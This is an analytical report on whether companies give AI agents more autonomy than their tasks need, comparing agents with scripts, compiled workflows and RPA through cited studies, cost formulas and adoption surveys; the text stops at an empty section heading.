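Often a company can't tell which of these situations it is in, and a trial is one way to find out. Suppose a pilot costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a gain of $1 million. Its expected gain is $200,000, which is $100,000 more than it costs. A company should therefore run it even though four out of five such pilots fail, and a list of failed pilots would not be a sign of bad judgement.

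Now suppose that simple automation would have captured $800,000 of that gain. The agent adds only $200,000, a 20% chance of that is worth $40,000, and the pilot loses $60,000 on average. If p is the chance of success, G the gain from the agent, S the part that simple automation would have captured, and c the cost, the pilot is worth:

p(G − S) − c

With these figures, it is worth running only if S is below $500,000.

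The calculation also assumes that the company stops each failed pilot at once. If it instead spends another $150,000 on every failure before giving up, that adds $120,000 to the expected cost, and a pilot with no simpler rival loses $20,000. Testing in stages has the opposite effect. If a $10,000 first stage exposes half the failures, the company spends the other $90,000 only 60% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

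| Circumstances | Expected net value |
|---|---|
| No simpler system would work, and failures stop at once | $100,000 |
| Simple automation would capture $800,000 | −$60,000 |
| No simpler system would work, but each failure costs another $150,000 | −$20,000 |
| No simpler system would work, and a $10,000 first stage exposes half the failures | $136,000 |

A company may discover the simple solution through a pilot. A shop might learn from its agent that 95% of refund requests follow a single rule, then replace the agent with that rule. The pilot would then deserve some credit for the $800,000, but the shop could have learned the same thing far more cheaply by going through last year's requests.

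A better reply is that many pilots can be cheap. At a cost of $10,000, even the pilot in the second row would be worth $30,000. Engineer's Codex has a good case for urging engineers to run far more experiments when they cost this little. *Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026) describes how the software company LaunchDarkly gave its engineers six weeks and $10,000 worth of AI use to rewrite a 66,000-line system, with a strict rule against disrupting customers. A trial with a spending limit and an end date gives the company most of the learning that defenders want, and it can't become a permanent expense unnoticed.

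### Whether a company can stop

An option to stop is worth little if stopping is expensive. Companies can easily cut their token use, as Uber showed, but withdrawing an agent that has taken over a process is harder. If the kettle shop has deleted its rule and let its clerk go, it must rebuild the rule and replace the clerk before it can switch the agent off. For the pilot with no simpler alternative, an exit cost of $125,000 for each failure would reduce the net value from $100,000 to zero.

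This puts two of the defenders' arguments in conflict. The first relies on spending that a company can reverse next quarter. In the second, the returns come from retraining people and reorganising work, which is slow to do and to undo. The ease of reversing cheap experiments is therefore no reason to undertake a deep reorganisation.

A manager whose reputation is tied to an agent programme also has a reason to ask for another six months rather than end it, and can cite the J-curve as a respectable argument for the extension. A company can guard against this by deciding, before a pilot begins, what result would end it.

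Dependence on a supplier is another risk. When Gergely met Sumner to ask about the port, the model used for it was unavailable because of US export controls, according to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. This did Bun little harm because the port was already finished. A shop that relied on a single model for refunds would have needed another model, or people, that same day.

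Some suppliers make switching easier. Sottiaux said that Codex is open source and accepts rivals' models, and that he wanted to win users with better products rather than lock-in. He added that if Codex didn't accept those models, anyone could copy the code and add support for them in ten lines. This protects a customer against dependence on one developer's model, but a customer that switches would still be without the clerk the agent replaced and would have to test the agent again with the new model.

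### Whether latecomers are shut out

Much of the argument depends on the claim that a company can't recover from falling behind, and there is little evidence for it. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company that lost its market because it adopted agents a year late. It may be too early to tell, since Salesforce, for example, began selling Agentforce in autumn 2024.

Companies that adopt agents later do pay less for tokens. The effective price of tokens fell by 41% between March and early September 2026, according to Ramp data reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Bun's port would cost about $89,000 at Fable 5.2's prices, compared with $165,000 at Fable 5's (excluding the surcharge for storing text). Waiting would have saved almost half of the token bill, but Bun's users would have put up with more months of crashes.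 Waiting does much less harm when a company's present system works well.

Defenders could answer, with some justification, that skills matter more than prices and that a latecomer can't simply buy them. Microsoft tested a coding agent on the code of .NET, its widely used programming platform, for ten months starting in May 2025. Toub, who drove GitHub's port, is a Microsoft engineer, and such practice inside the company may well have helped.

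But much of what made the two rewrites possible did not come from experience with agents. Sumner had written the first version of Bun and had translated a large program by hand before. Bun also had a huge test suite that worked regardless of the language the program was written in. A company can write tests and document its processes without using agents. This would make it easier to adopt agents later, and the tests would be useful even if it never did.

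### Whether learning needs real permissions

Even where practice with agents is valuable, the agents may not need the power to act alone. Microsoft chose .NET for its experiment because the code was complex, critical and closely scrutinised, so the agent was doing real work, but it didn't need unrestricted access to do it. A GitHub employee explained in a 2025 forum thread, *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent*, that the agent could write only to its own branch, a separate line of development, and that its code had to go through a pull request before anyone could merge it.

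The kettle shop could similarly have its agent read real requests and recommend refunds while the clerk went on making the payments, so the trial would put none of the shop's money at risk. After a few hundred cases, the shop would know how often the agent and the clerk disagreed, which of them was right, and how often a simple rule would have given the same answer.

Such a trial can't show how customers will behave once they know that software decides their refunds, or whether a clerk who approves hundreds of correct recommendations will still notice a wrong one. Bun's regressions also got past more than a million checks. To learn about such problems, a shop eventually has to let the agent pay refunds, but it can start with those under $20.

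## Can simpler automation do the same work?

A company can test whether a rule would handle its refunds as well as an agent, and researchers have made similar comparisons on other office tasks. Simpler automation usually matched or beat agents when someone could set out the steps in advance, and it ran much faster. Agents took less time to set up, and language models were still needed to read messy documents. Most of the experiments are small and several used cheap or old models, so they are better evidence of which kinds of task need an agent than of how often the best current agents fail.

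### Code that a model writes once

The strongest alternative to an agent may be a program written by a language model. The model works out the procedure once, and ordinary software then repeats it. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this compilation and tests it with Claude Opus 4.5 on 400 tasks from a public benchmark. In each task, the system has to choose the right function for a plain-language request and fill in its parameters.

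The compiled programs completed 384 of the 400 tasks (96%), and checks before deployment caught all 16 failures. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, and running it took none. Asking the model directly took 552 tokens per request, so the two approaches had used the same number of tokens after about 17 requests (9,600 ÷ 552). After 1,000 requests, the program had used 57 times fewer tokens.

The test compared compiled code with a single model call, and an agent's loop would normally use more tokens than that. Trooskens and colleagues don't report how many of the 400 tasks the direct call got right, so the test shows that compiled code was cheaper but not that it was as accurate. Five of the researchers work at XY.AI Labs, which works on this kind of automation.

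The second test used 5,680 invoices with poor scans and many layouts. A version without a model, which searched the text for fixed patterns, correctly read only 20.3% of key fields such as the invoice number and total. Asking the model directly got 80.0% right. In a third version, fixed code ran the process and called the model only to read the fields. It also got 80.0% right, and did better than the direct call on the lines of each invoice (80.4% against 74.5%). The task therefore needed a model to read the invoices, but fixed code could direct the process.

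*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis et al., 2026) compares an actual agent with workflows for the same tasks. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, in a simulated set of everyday apps. It handled three kinds of request: following every artist in a genre who has enough followers, moving an alarm and switching off the others, and deleting songs released before or after a given year. The same model then used 46 recordings of successful agent runs to write a workflow for each kind of request.

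On 30 new cases, the workflows succeeded every time and the agent succeeded 29 times. A typical workflow run took 0.6 seconds, while a typical agent run took 46 seconds and cost 98 times as much. In its only failure, the agent set the alarms correctly but returned a time where the test expected no answer.

On average, each workflow run still needed a model to answer one small question, such as which of the genres in the database the user meant. Using the agent's own model for those questions instead of a small specialised one raised the cost sevenfold. The workflows still cost only a twentieth as much as the agent, so nearly all the saving came from removing the agent's loop.

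The saving in dollars was tiny, however. A thousand agent runs cost about $2.64, and the workflows paid for themselves after 31 to 50 runs only because each cost between 6 and 13 cents to produce. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, one hour spent checking a workflow would cost as much as nearly 23,000 agent runs. With a model this cheap, speed and predictability are better reasons to compile a task than saving money on tokens.

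The new cases also repeated the recorded requests with different users, songs and alarms. When the compiler had only one recording, the alarm workflow solved four of ten cases and the song workflow two, because the compiler had included details of that one request in the procedure. Three recordings were enough to fix this. Requests that none of the recordings cover would still need an agent or a person.

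Compilation can also fail. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu et al., 2026) tested it on seven tasks in phone, desktop and web applications, such as adding a contact or posting a comment. Of 20 attempts with three models, 11 produced a program that passed its checks. None of the models produced a passing program for saving a marker on a map, although each attempt started from three completed agent runs.

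A successful program saved as many tokens as it took to create after 2 to 16 uses, not counting failed attempts. For one of the models, the median failure used 6.6 times as many tokens as the median success. If that ratio held generally and there were nine failures for every eleven successes, each working program would take about six times as many tokens to create as the successful attempt alone, and about six times as many uses to recover them.

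On phone tasks, the programs that passed succeeded in 178 of 180 runs, compared with 157 for agents given the same inputs. Sixteen of the agents' 23 failures came from one model on one task, adding calendar events, so the gap elsewhere was small. The comparison also excludes every task for which compilation failed, where only the agent could do the work.

### Agents against RPA

Some researchers have long expected agents to replace robotic process automation (RPA). *ProAgent* (2023) proposed "agentic process automation" as the next step after RPA. Two later studies compared agents with conventional scripts.

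*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared UiPath, a leading RPA product, with an AI agent on three standard exercises for RPA developers. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and operated a computer through its screen. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent on a real task at a Brazilian breast clinic, where a doctor had been downloading mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website by hand. The agent ran on the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite. The script and the agent each processed the same 69 patients' reports twice, a week apart.

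| Task | RPA | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a web form from a spreadsheet | 10 of 10 runs, 140 seconds | 0 of 1 run |
| Watching for a fall in a share price | 10 of 10 runs, 54 seconds | 9 of 10 runs, 110 seconds |
| Copying data from four invoices | 10 of 10 runs, 20 seconds | 6 of 10 runs, 203 seconds |
| Downloading medical reports | 142 of 142 reports, 16 seconds per patient | 137 of 142 reports, 207 seconds per patient |

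RPA was clearly faster. The evidence on reliability is weaker, because ten runs are too few to rule out chance even for the invoices (p = 0.087). The form-filling agent failed because its software kept freezing, although Průcha and colleagues found that the model had located the right fields. They used a model from May 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

The agent was much faster to set up. The invoice script took about 240 minutes to develop, including roughly an hour of learning and an hour spent on a developer's mistake, while the agent's instructions took about 15. For the share price, the script took 38 minutes and the agent's instructions took 10. Each agent run on the invoices cost about $0.28. If a developer costs $60 an hour, the extra 225 minutes cost $225, and the script pays for itself after about 800 runs. A company that processes invoices every day could reach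 that number, but one that needs the data once a quarter almost certainly wouldn't.

In the clinic's case, the agent cost $0.187 per report and the script $0.030. That is a difference of $157 per thousand reports, which would pay for little of a programmer's time, and Schulz and colleagues don't report how long either system took to build. The errors matter more. With the same patients and instructions, the agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and the researchers could not explain why. It also downloaded 11 documents it should not have. The script downloaded five such documents, but its developers traced them to a fault in how it selected part of the web page and fixed it.

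The developers had already moved part of the clinic agent's work, filtering and downloading reports, into ordinary code, and left the model to navigate the website. The script was still more accurate than the agent and 13 times faster.

### When the interface changes

The usual argument for replacing RPA with an agent is that scripts break when someone redesigns a screen. Neither study tested this properly. The laboratory's website never changed. The web form's layout changed in every round of the exercise, but the script still completed all ten runs, presumably because its developer knew about the changes and could prepare for them. Unannounced changes are harder for a script to handle.

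An agent can look at the new screen and try something else. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) describes a website-testing agent that recovered from 67% of errors that would have stopped a fixed script. That is a substantial advantage, though a company would still need someone to deal with the remaining errors.

A company can also keep the script and call a model only to repair it. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) used scripts to collect answers from websites. About 5% of the scripts needed repair during the evaluation because a site had changed, and a repair agent fixed them all. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) examines how automatic repair fails in software resembling a large company's, where the agents also decided what to test. Automatic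 repair therefore looks promising for small changes to a web page, but it may not work on a complicated internal system.

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) combines an agent with simpler automation. After the agent succeeds at a task, the software turns the run into a program that checks the screen before each step. If the screen looks wrong, the program hands the task back to the agent. Repeat runs were 8.5 to 13 times as fast as using the agent from the start, and the replayed steps needed no model.

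The most troublesome programs ran to the end without doing the job. For example, one might press "save" on a contact form while the name field was still empty. Li therefore reran each new program from the beginning and stored it only if a separate check confirmed the result. Without that check, the system got worse with use as it accumulated faulty programs. Ordinary RPA scripts can fail silently too, so a company that chooses them for their predictability still has to check the results.

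Tasks also vary in how much of them can run without the model. *Activity Frames* (2026) analysed 20 recurring computer routines and found that software could safely replay a median of 41.5% of the steps. It estimated that replaying those steps would cut the cost of an agent that works everything out afresh by 41%, while giving the agent a stored plan to follow would cut it by 83%. These estimates are based on token counts rather than actual bills, but they suggest that when many steps vary, giving an agent a plan can be cheaper than scripting some of the steps.

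### How many runs justify a script

The choice between a script and an agent often depends on how many times the task will run. Suppose a script costs $20,000 to build and $2,000 to repair each time the interface changes. An agent costs $5,000 to set up and $0.10 per run, and adapts to changes by itself. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) The script becomes cheaper when the number of runs exceeds:

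(cost of building the script + cost of repairs − cost of setting up the agent) ÷ cost per agent run

With four changes in the first year, the script costs $28,000 and is cheaper than the agent above 230,000 runs. If a coding model cuts the cost of building the script to $6,000 and of each repair to $500, the total falls to $8,000 and the threshold to 30,000 runs. The company builds the script only once, so over three years, with four changes a year, the thresholds fall to 130,000 and about 23,000 runs a year.

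Cheaper tokens have the opposite effect. At $0.05 per run, both first-year thresholds double. Better models therefore don't automatically favour agents.

The calculation so far ignores supervision, mistakes and the cases that a script can't settle. In the invented kettle shop, checking the agent's work and paying for its extra wrong refunds cost $3,500 for 10,000 requests, or $0.35 each. The shop's rule also had a running cost, because a clerk handled one request in twenty at $6 each, which adds $0.30 per request. Adding these amounts to the example changes the first-year thresholds considerably:

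| Costs included | Conventional script wins above | Script written with a coding model wins above |
|---|---|---|
| Building, repairs and model fees | 230,000 runs | 30,000 runs |
| Also supervision of the agent and its extra mistakes | 51,000 runs | 6,700 runs |
| Also a clerk for the script's unsettled cases | 153,000 runs | 20,000 runs |

An accurate comparison includes both supervision, which adds to the cost of the agent, and the clerk, who adds to the cost of the script. For a task with 5,000 runs a year, the agent is cheaper in every row. Critics who assume a script is always cheaper are therefore wrong about many small tasks, provided the agent does them well enough.

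### How errors compound and how agents correct them

The earlier figure of 82% for ten steps at 98% reliability each assumes that errors are independent and that the agent corrects none of them. Under these assumptions, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each step right.

Current agents do correct some of their errors. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance becomes:

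(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

The website-testing agent's recovery rate of 67% gives a rough idea of the effect, although its researchers measured it on a different kind of task:

| Steps | No correction | 67% of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 94% |
| 20 | 67% | 88% |
| 50 | 36% | 72% |

The agent tested by García-Carrasco and colleagues did better than the figures in either column. It made about ten model calls per task and succeeded in 29 of 30 tasks. An agent that got 99.7% of its calls right, after correcting its own mistakes, would average the same success rate. Assuming 98% reliability per step is therefore too pessimistic for simple tasks, even with a cheap model.

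Self-correction works best on errors the agent can detect. If the agent looks for a button that no longer exists, it gets an error message and can search elsewhere. But if it refunds the wrong customer, the payment system still reports success, so the agent has no reason to check. For such errors, r may be close to zero, and a long task remains risky.

Errors are also rarely independent. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) simulated software that worked through a company's purchase orders and passed uncertain steps to a person. Multiplying the reliabilities of the individual steps predicted that 40% of orders would go through without an uncaught mismatch between the software's decisions and what staff had done. In the simulation, 50% did. Once an order was on a routine path, the later decisions tended to be easy too.

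A workflow reduces the problem by giving the model fewer decisions. If a workflow needs only one model call, and that call is right 98% of the time, the workflow succeeds 98% of the time as long as its fixed steps work. Fixed steps can also fail, but they fail the same way every time, so a developer can reproduce and fix the fault.

It is hard to make an agent as predictable as fixed code. A model normally picks each word partly at random, but engineers can switch off this randomness. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tried this with three agents that operate computers, then also gave them a fixed plan. Neither change made all three more reliable. A company that needs the same result every time is better off using fixed code for the steps that allow it.

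### Vivint's customer surveys

Vivint, a home-security company, used Salesforce's Agentforce for customer service and wanted a satisfaction survey sent after each conversation. The Information reported in late 2025 that the agent sometimes failed to send it. Fixed triggers then replaced the agent for starting the survey.

Salesforce disputes that this was a retreat from language models. Its case is reasonable because the triggers replaced only one step, and understanding customers' questions may well require a model. Salesforce also recommends a fixed flow for simple work such as a clothing return.

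But sending the same survey after every conversation requires no judgement. A trigger can do it more reliably and without using any tokens, so the agent didn't need autonomy for that task. The case shows that a company can have a good reason to buy an agent and still give it work that a script should do. It isn't evidence that Vivint should have replaced the whole agent, or that Salesforce had oversold it.

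### Which tasks need an agent

Trooskens and colleagues recommend fixed code if every step has a clear right answer, code that calls a model if only some steps require interpretation, and an agent if the order of steps has to be decided during the work. This is close to the model developers' advice. The invoices and many refund requests belong in the middle group.

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that companies should use models mainly to turn text into structured data and leave decisions to databases and explicit rules. Two of the three work at Microsoft and SAP, which sell AI to businesses, so they aren't arguing for their employers' most obvious interest. But part of their mathematical argument compares a model that can't consult the company's records with a system that can. An agent with a search tool can consult those records too, so that part is not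 a reason to prefer a workflow to an agent.

The experiments are a better guide. They suggest looking at these features of a task:

| Feature | Favours a script or workflow | Favours an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Someone can write it down in advance | It depends on what each step uncovers |
| Volume | The same request comes up thousands of times | Each kind of request comes up a few times |
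| Interface | It is stable, or the company controls it | It changes often and without warning |
| Mistakes | They are costly or hard to notice | They are visible and easy to reverse |

Messy text isn't in the table because one model call inside a workflow can often read it. A task can also have features from both columns. For example, a bank investigating suspicious payments might be unable to predict the order of the steps, even though mistakes are very costly. It could let an agent gather the evidence and have a person make the decision. Taking the model out of the running process also improves security, because an outsider then has no model to mislead.

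Managers often don't know how predictable their processes are, but they may be able to find out from their software's logs. Pal and Bhattacharya developed their method on a log of 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company, with about 1.6 million events. They grouped the events into 668 situations by the latest activity, the type of item, its value and whether a person or a system was acting. They then counted what happened next in each situation.

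A situation qualified for autonomous handling if it passed three tests. The log had to contain at least 50 examples of it, the amounts of money could not be too large, and the next step had to be predictable enough. They measured predictability by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in which step i came next. If the same step always follows, H is zero. If one step follows 95% of the time and another follows 5% of the time, H is 0.29 bits. If four steps are equally likely, H is 2 bits.

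With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps passed, but every step passed in only 49.6% of cases. Lowering the limit to 1.5 bits reduced these shares to 53.3% and 7.1%. A manager who hears that software could handle most of the steps in a process might therefore greatly overestimate how many cases it could complete alone.

In a test on later cases from the same log, with the 2-bit limit, 63.7% of the steps the simulated software chose on its own matched what staff or systems had actually done. It completed only 16.1% of cases without a person's help or a mismatch. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since two next steps may both be acceptable, but a company would want far better agreement before letting such a system approve purchases.

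Pal and Bhattacharya call this software an agent, but it picks the most common next step from a table, which makes it deterministic automation by the definition used here. Their results therefore show where a very simple rule would work and where it would fail. If the next step is almost always the same, a company can write the rule and doesn't need an agent. A limit of 2 bits is much too high for identifying such cases, because it allows four equally likely next steps.

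High entropy doesn't prove that a step needs an agent either. Changes to the approval of a purchase order had the highest entropy in the log, at 3.19 bits, but the staff handling them may have been following a clear policy using an email or contract that the log didn't include. A company could test this by giving a model those documents for a few hundred past cases and asking it what should happen next. If the model usually gets the right answer in a single call, a workflow is enough. Only the steps that remain hard to predict are candidates for an agent.

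## How much autonomy have companies really deployed?

Simpler automation could do some of the work that companies give to agents. The amount of unneeded autonomy depends on how many companies use agents and how much those agents decide on their own. In 2025 surveys, the share of companies with agents ranged from 7% to 79%. Researchers who examined how the systems work found that most gave the model little freedom, but autonomy has since grown, especially in programming.

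### Why the adoption figures conflict

The highest figure comes from PwC's late April 2025 survey of 308 US executives, 79% of whom said their companies were already adopting AI agents. But "adopting" can mean very little. Only 17% of the adopters, or about 13% of all the companies, had agents in almost all their workflows. PwC concedes that reports of full adoption "often reflect excitement about what agentic capabilities could enable", and that many employees just use agentic features built into business software.

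Three months later PYMNTS (2025), a business publisher, surveyed 60 finance chiefs at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Only 6.7% (four people) were using agentic AI, and another 5% were piloting or testing it. With a sample this small, the true share using it could plausibly be from 3% to 16%. Even 16% is far below 79%, and growth can't explain the gap because the later survey has the lower figure.

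McKinsey (2025) surveyed 1,993 people in summer 2025. Of these, 62% said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, and 23% said they were scaling them, meaning expanding their use in at least one part of the business (IDM, *McKinsey*). No more than 10% reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing. The 2026 edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share hardly changed, at 22%.

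Gartner (2025), which advises companies on buying technology, surveyed 360 IT leaders in mid-2025. It found that 75% were piloting, deploying or running "some form of AI agents", but only 15% were even considering fully autonomous ones.

The best official statistic covers all kinds of AI. In the nationally representative survey behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks.

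| Source | Date | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, consultancy | April 2025 | 308 US executives | Whether the company is adopting agents | 79% |
| Gartner, technology adviser | May–June 2025 | 360 IT leaders at firms with 250 or more staff | "Some form of AI agents" | 75% piloting, deploying or running them |
| Gartner, same survey | May–June 2025 | The same 360 | Agents that need no human oversight | 15% considering, piloting or deploying them |
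| McKinsey, consultancy | June–July 2025 | 1,993 people worldwide | AI that plans and carries out several steps of a workflow | 62% at least experimenting, 23% scaling |
| PYMNTS, publisher | July 2025 | 60 finance chiefs at large US firms | Use of agentic AI | 6.7% using, 5% piloting |
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025–May 2026 | Representative sample of US firms | Any AI, in any business function | 17–20% using |
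| Tinkoff and colleagues, for McKinsey | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people worldwide | AI that plans and carries out several steps of a workflow | 40% of large and 22% of smaller organisations scaling |

Both Gartner figures come from the same 360 people, so the wording must account for the gap between 75% and 15%. At least four in five of the companies with some form of agent weren't even considering one that runs without oversight. By the definition used here, the true share probably lies between the two figures. The 15% excludes agents that choose their own steps but stop for approval, such as a refund agent that waits for a clerk, and the 75% may well include chatbots that don't choose their own steps.

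People mean different things by "AI agents". In a survey reported in PwC India's *Agentic AI*, 32% of respondents associated the term with autonomous decision-making workflows, 20% with chatbots powered by generative AI, and the rest with something in between. Definitions of "in production" vary too. Depending on the threshold, estimates go as low as 5%, or 2% for production at scale, according to *DEMM-Bench* (2026).

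Who answers matters too. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's 2026 respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. In roughly the same months, the Census Bureau found such use at only 37% of US firms with 250 or more employees. Both questions were about AI in general, so confusion over the word "agent" can't explain the difference. People who answer a consultancy's questions about AI seem to work for unusually keen companies. (The consultancies also earn money from that keenness.)

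The Census Bureau's figure for AI use is pulled down because it counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, puts AI use at 18% of firms but at 32% when it weights firms by employment. The Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Reported adoption roughly doubled, from around 9% in mid-2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026) to about 18% at the end of the year (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The new question explains only part of that increase, because use had already grown by 68% in the year to September under the old wording.

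The official figure is still a rough ceiling, because a firm can't use agents without using AI. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of US firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, so the share using agents should be lower than that, and much lower than most of the surveys suggest. It could be a little higher if managers don't know what their staff use, for example if a programmer runs an agent without the owner's knowledge. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without formal adoption by the firm.

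### Ordinary software under a new name

Some of the products in these surveys are chatbots or scripts that vendors have relabeled as agents, a practice called agent washing. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents actually sold them.

Gartner's announcement doesn't name the 130 vendors or describe the test they passed, so outsiders can't check the number. The estimate also counts vendors, and a few large ones may make most of the sales, so most customers could be buying real agents even if most vendors sell none. And the estimate is almost eighteen months old. A vendor that had only a chatbot in 2025 can now build a real agent fairly cheaply, so there are probably many more than 130 vendors selling them.

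When a product is agent-washed, the critics' complaint becomes one about wasted money rather than unnecessary autonomy. Suppose the kettle shop pays $10,000 a year for a "refund agent" that is really a fixed rule. The shop could have maintained the rule itself for $2,000, so it wastes $8,000 a year. But no model decides who gets a refund, so a customer can't get one by arguing with the software, and the software has no more autonomy than before. In the economists' terms, the vendor has overcharged the shop but not overtreated it. A survey would still count the shop as an agent user.

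Some of the apparent overuse of agents therefore wastes money without adding autonomy, though nobody has measured how much. Gartner (2025) also surveyed marketing technology leaders, and 45% of those with agents in pilots or production said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. The shortfall could be due to agent washing or to real agents that do the job badly.

In June 2025, Gartner's Anushree Verma made a separate criticism that many uses sold as agentic "don't require agentic implementations". This is a direct claim about unnecessary autonomy from a firm that expects agents to become common, but Gartner gave no figure for it. Accusations of agent washing could make this problem worse, because a vendor can make its label accurate by adding a real agent loop, which may give customers autonomy they don't need.

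Mislabelling can also hide autonomy. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5%. A company could acquire such an agent through a software update without anyone deciding that a task required one.

### Inside the systems that companies call agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how deployed agents work rather than how many companies have them. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users, with 14 systems in full production and six in final pilots. They also surveyed agent builders online and received 306 valid responses. Their main results cover the 86 respondents who said their system was in production or in a pilot.

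Of the 20 teams, 16 had fixed the overall order of the work in advance. One insurance system, for example, always looks up the customer's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage, such as deciding whether a case needs a person, but it can't change the sequence. By the definition used here, such a system is closer to a workflow than to an agent. Only one team let its agents explore without constraints, and it kept them in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks on their output.

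The survey supports the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps a system could take before it needed a person's input. Of the 60 people with deployed systems who answered, 41 (68%) said ten or fewer, and 28 of those said four or fewer. Ten people said tens of steps, and four said there was no limit.

The 68% is weaker evidence of low autonomy than it appears, because a short run can still be autonomous. The kettle refund took five actions, and an agent that chose all five and issued the refund without asking anyone would count among the 68%. The interviews are better evidence because they cover who decided the order of the steps.

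Engineers also seem to limit agents' autonomy deliberately. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in a company's computer systems and suggests repairs, and engineers decide which to carry out. The teams gave reliability as the main reason for such limits.

Even so, 83% of the builders who had evaluated alternatives said they would choose the agentic system if the choice were entirely theirs. They build agents for a living, which makes their preference weaker evidence. Pan and colleagues don't say how many people the 83% is based on, but the number was probably small, since only 31 answered a related question about how they evaluated their systems. The alternatives also included human labour, so a builder who found an agent faster than a clerk could be counted in the 83% without having considered a script.

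Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their study favours successful projects. They recruited through professional networks and events about agents, and interviewed only teams whose agents had real users. A company that gave an agent too much freedom and shut it down when it failed would not be among the 20 teams interviewed, so the study may understate how much autonomy companies tried. When the researchers included prototypes and research systems, they found longer runs and more systems without a limit. Companies may have reduced the autonomy before deployment, or they may never have deployed the more autonomous systems.

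Respondents also decided what counted as an agent, and the questionnaire explicitly allowed them to include assistants. The study is therefore a better guide to what people call agents than to agents in the strict sense.

The study's age matters more, because the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have far surpassed. Limits that made sense for those models may now be stricter than necessary. Several teams were already experimenting with letting agents decide what to do next.

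### Longer runs in 2026

Usage records provide the most direct evidence that autonomy has grown. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. They then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. A typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth was confined to a small minority of very long stretches.

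Users also gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. The agent did gain autonomy, but experienced users seem to have kept supervising it by watching and stepping in instead of approving every step.

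Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a survey of large companies by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Respondents said that people check 69% of agents' decisions, and about half of agent projects were still trials. Both companies have something to sell, and Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the actions. But if the figures are roughly right, more than a quarter of what agents did in these samples had no person checking it.

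Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than customers give them. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that customers need more.

Anthropic's data end in February 2026, and some later runs were much longer, such as the supervised 11-day port of Bun. That was programming, which also accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample. No other field made up more than a few per cent. Tinkoff and colleagues likewise found agents most widely scaled in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, though no more than 12% of respondents had scaled them in any one function. The growth is real, but most of it has been in work where tests can catch many of an agent's mistakes, so it is weak evidence about tasks such as handling refunds or expense claims.

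McKinsey's two surveys also suggest that organisations already using agents are expanding their use faster than new ones are adopting them. In the 2026 survey, about 64% of large and small organisations combined were at least experimenting with agents, barely up from 62% in 2025. The share scaling them rose from 23% to about 29%. Other 2026 surveys give lower figures. Enterprise DNA reports a Gartner finding that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, while over 60% expected to within two years. In Gartner (2026), just 22% of 1,303 respondents said their organisations had scaled AI of any kind across several business units or put it first in everything they do.

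Forecasts of the number of agents are far more dramatic. *Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI* (2026) reports a prediction that Fortune 500 companies will each have 150,000 agents by 2028, compared with an average of about 15 in 2025. That would be a ten-thousandfold increase. Such a count depends heavily on what people call one agent. The port of Bun could count as 64 agents or as one project. A company that gives each of its 50,000 employees three assistants for summarising documents would reach 150,000 with almost no autonomy, while a single agent with access to the payment system could have a lot.

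### Did anyone try something simpler?

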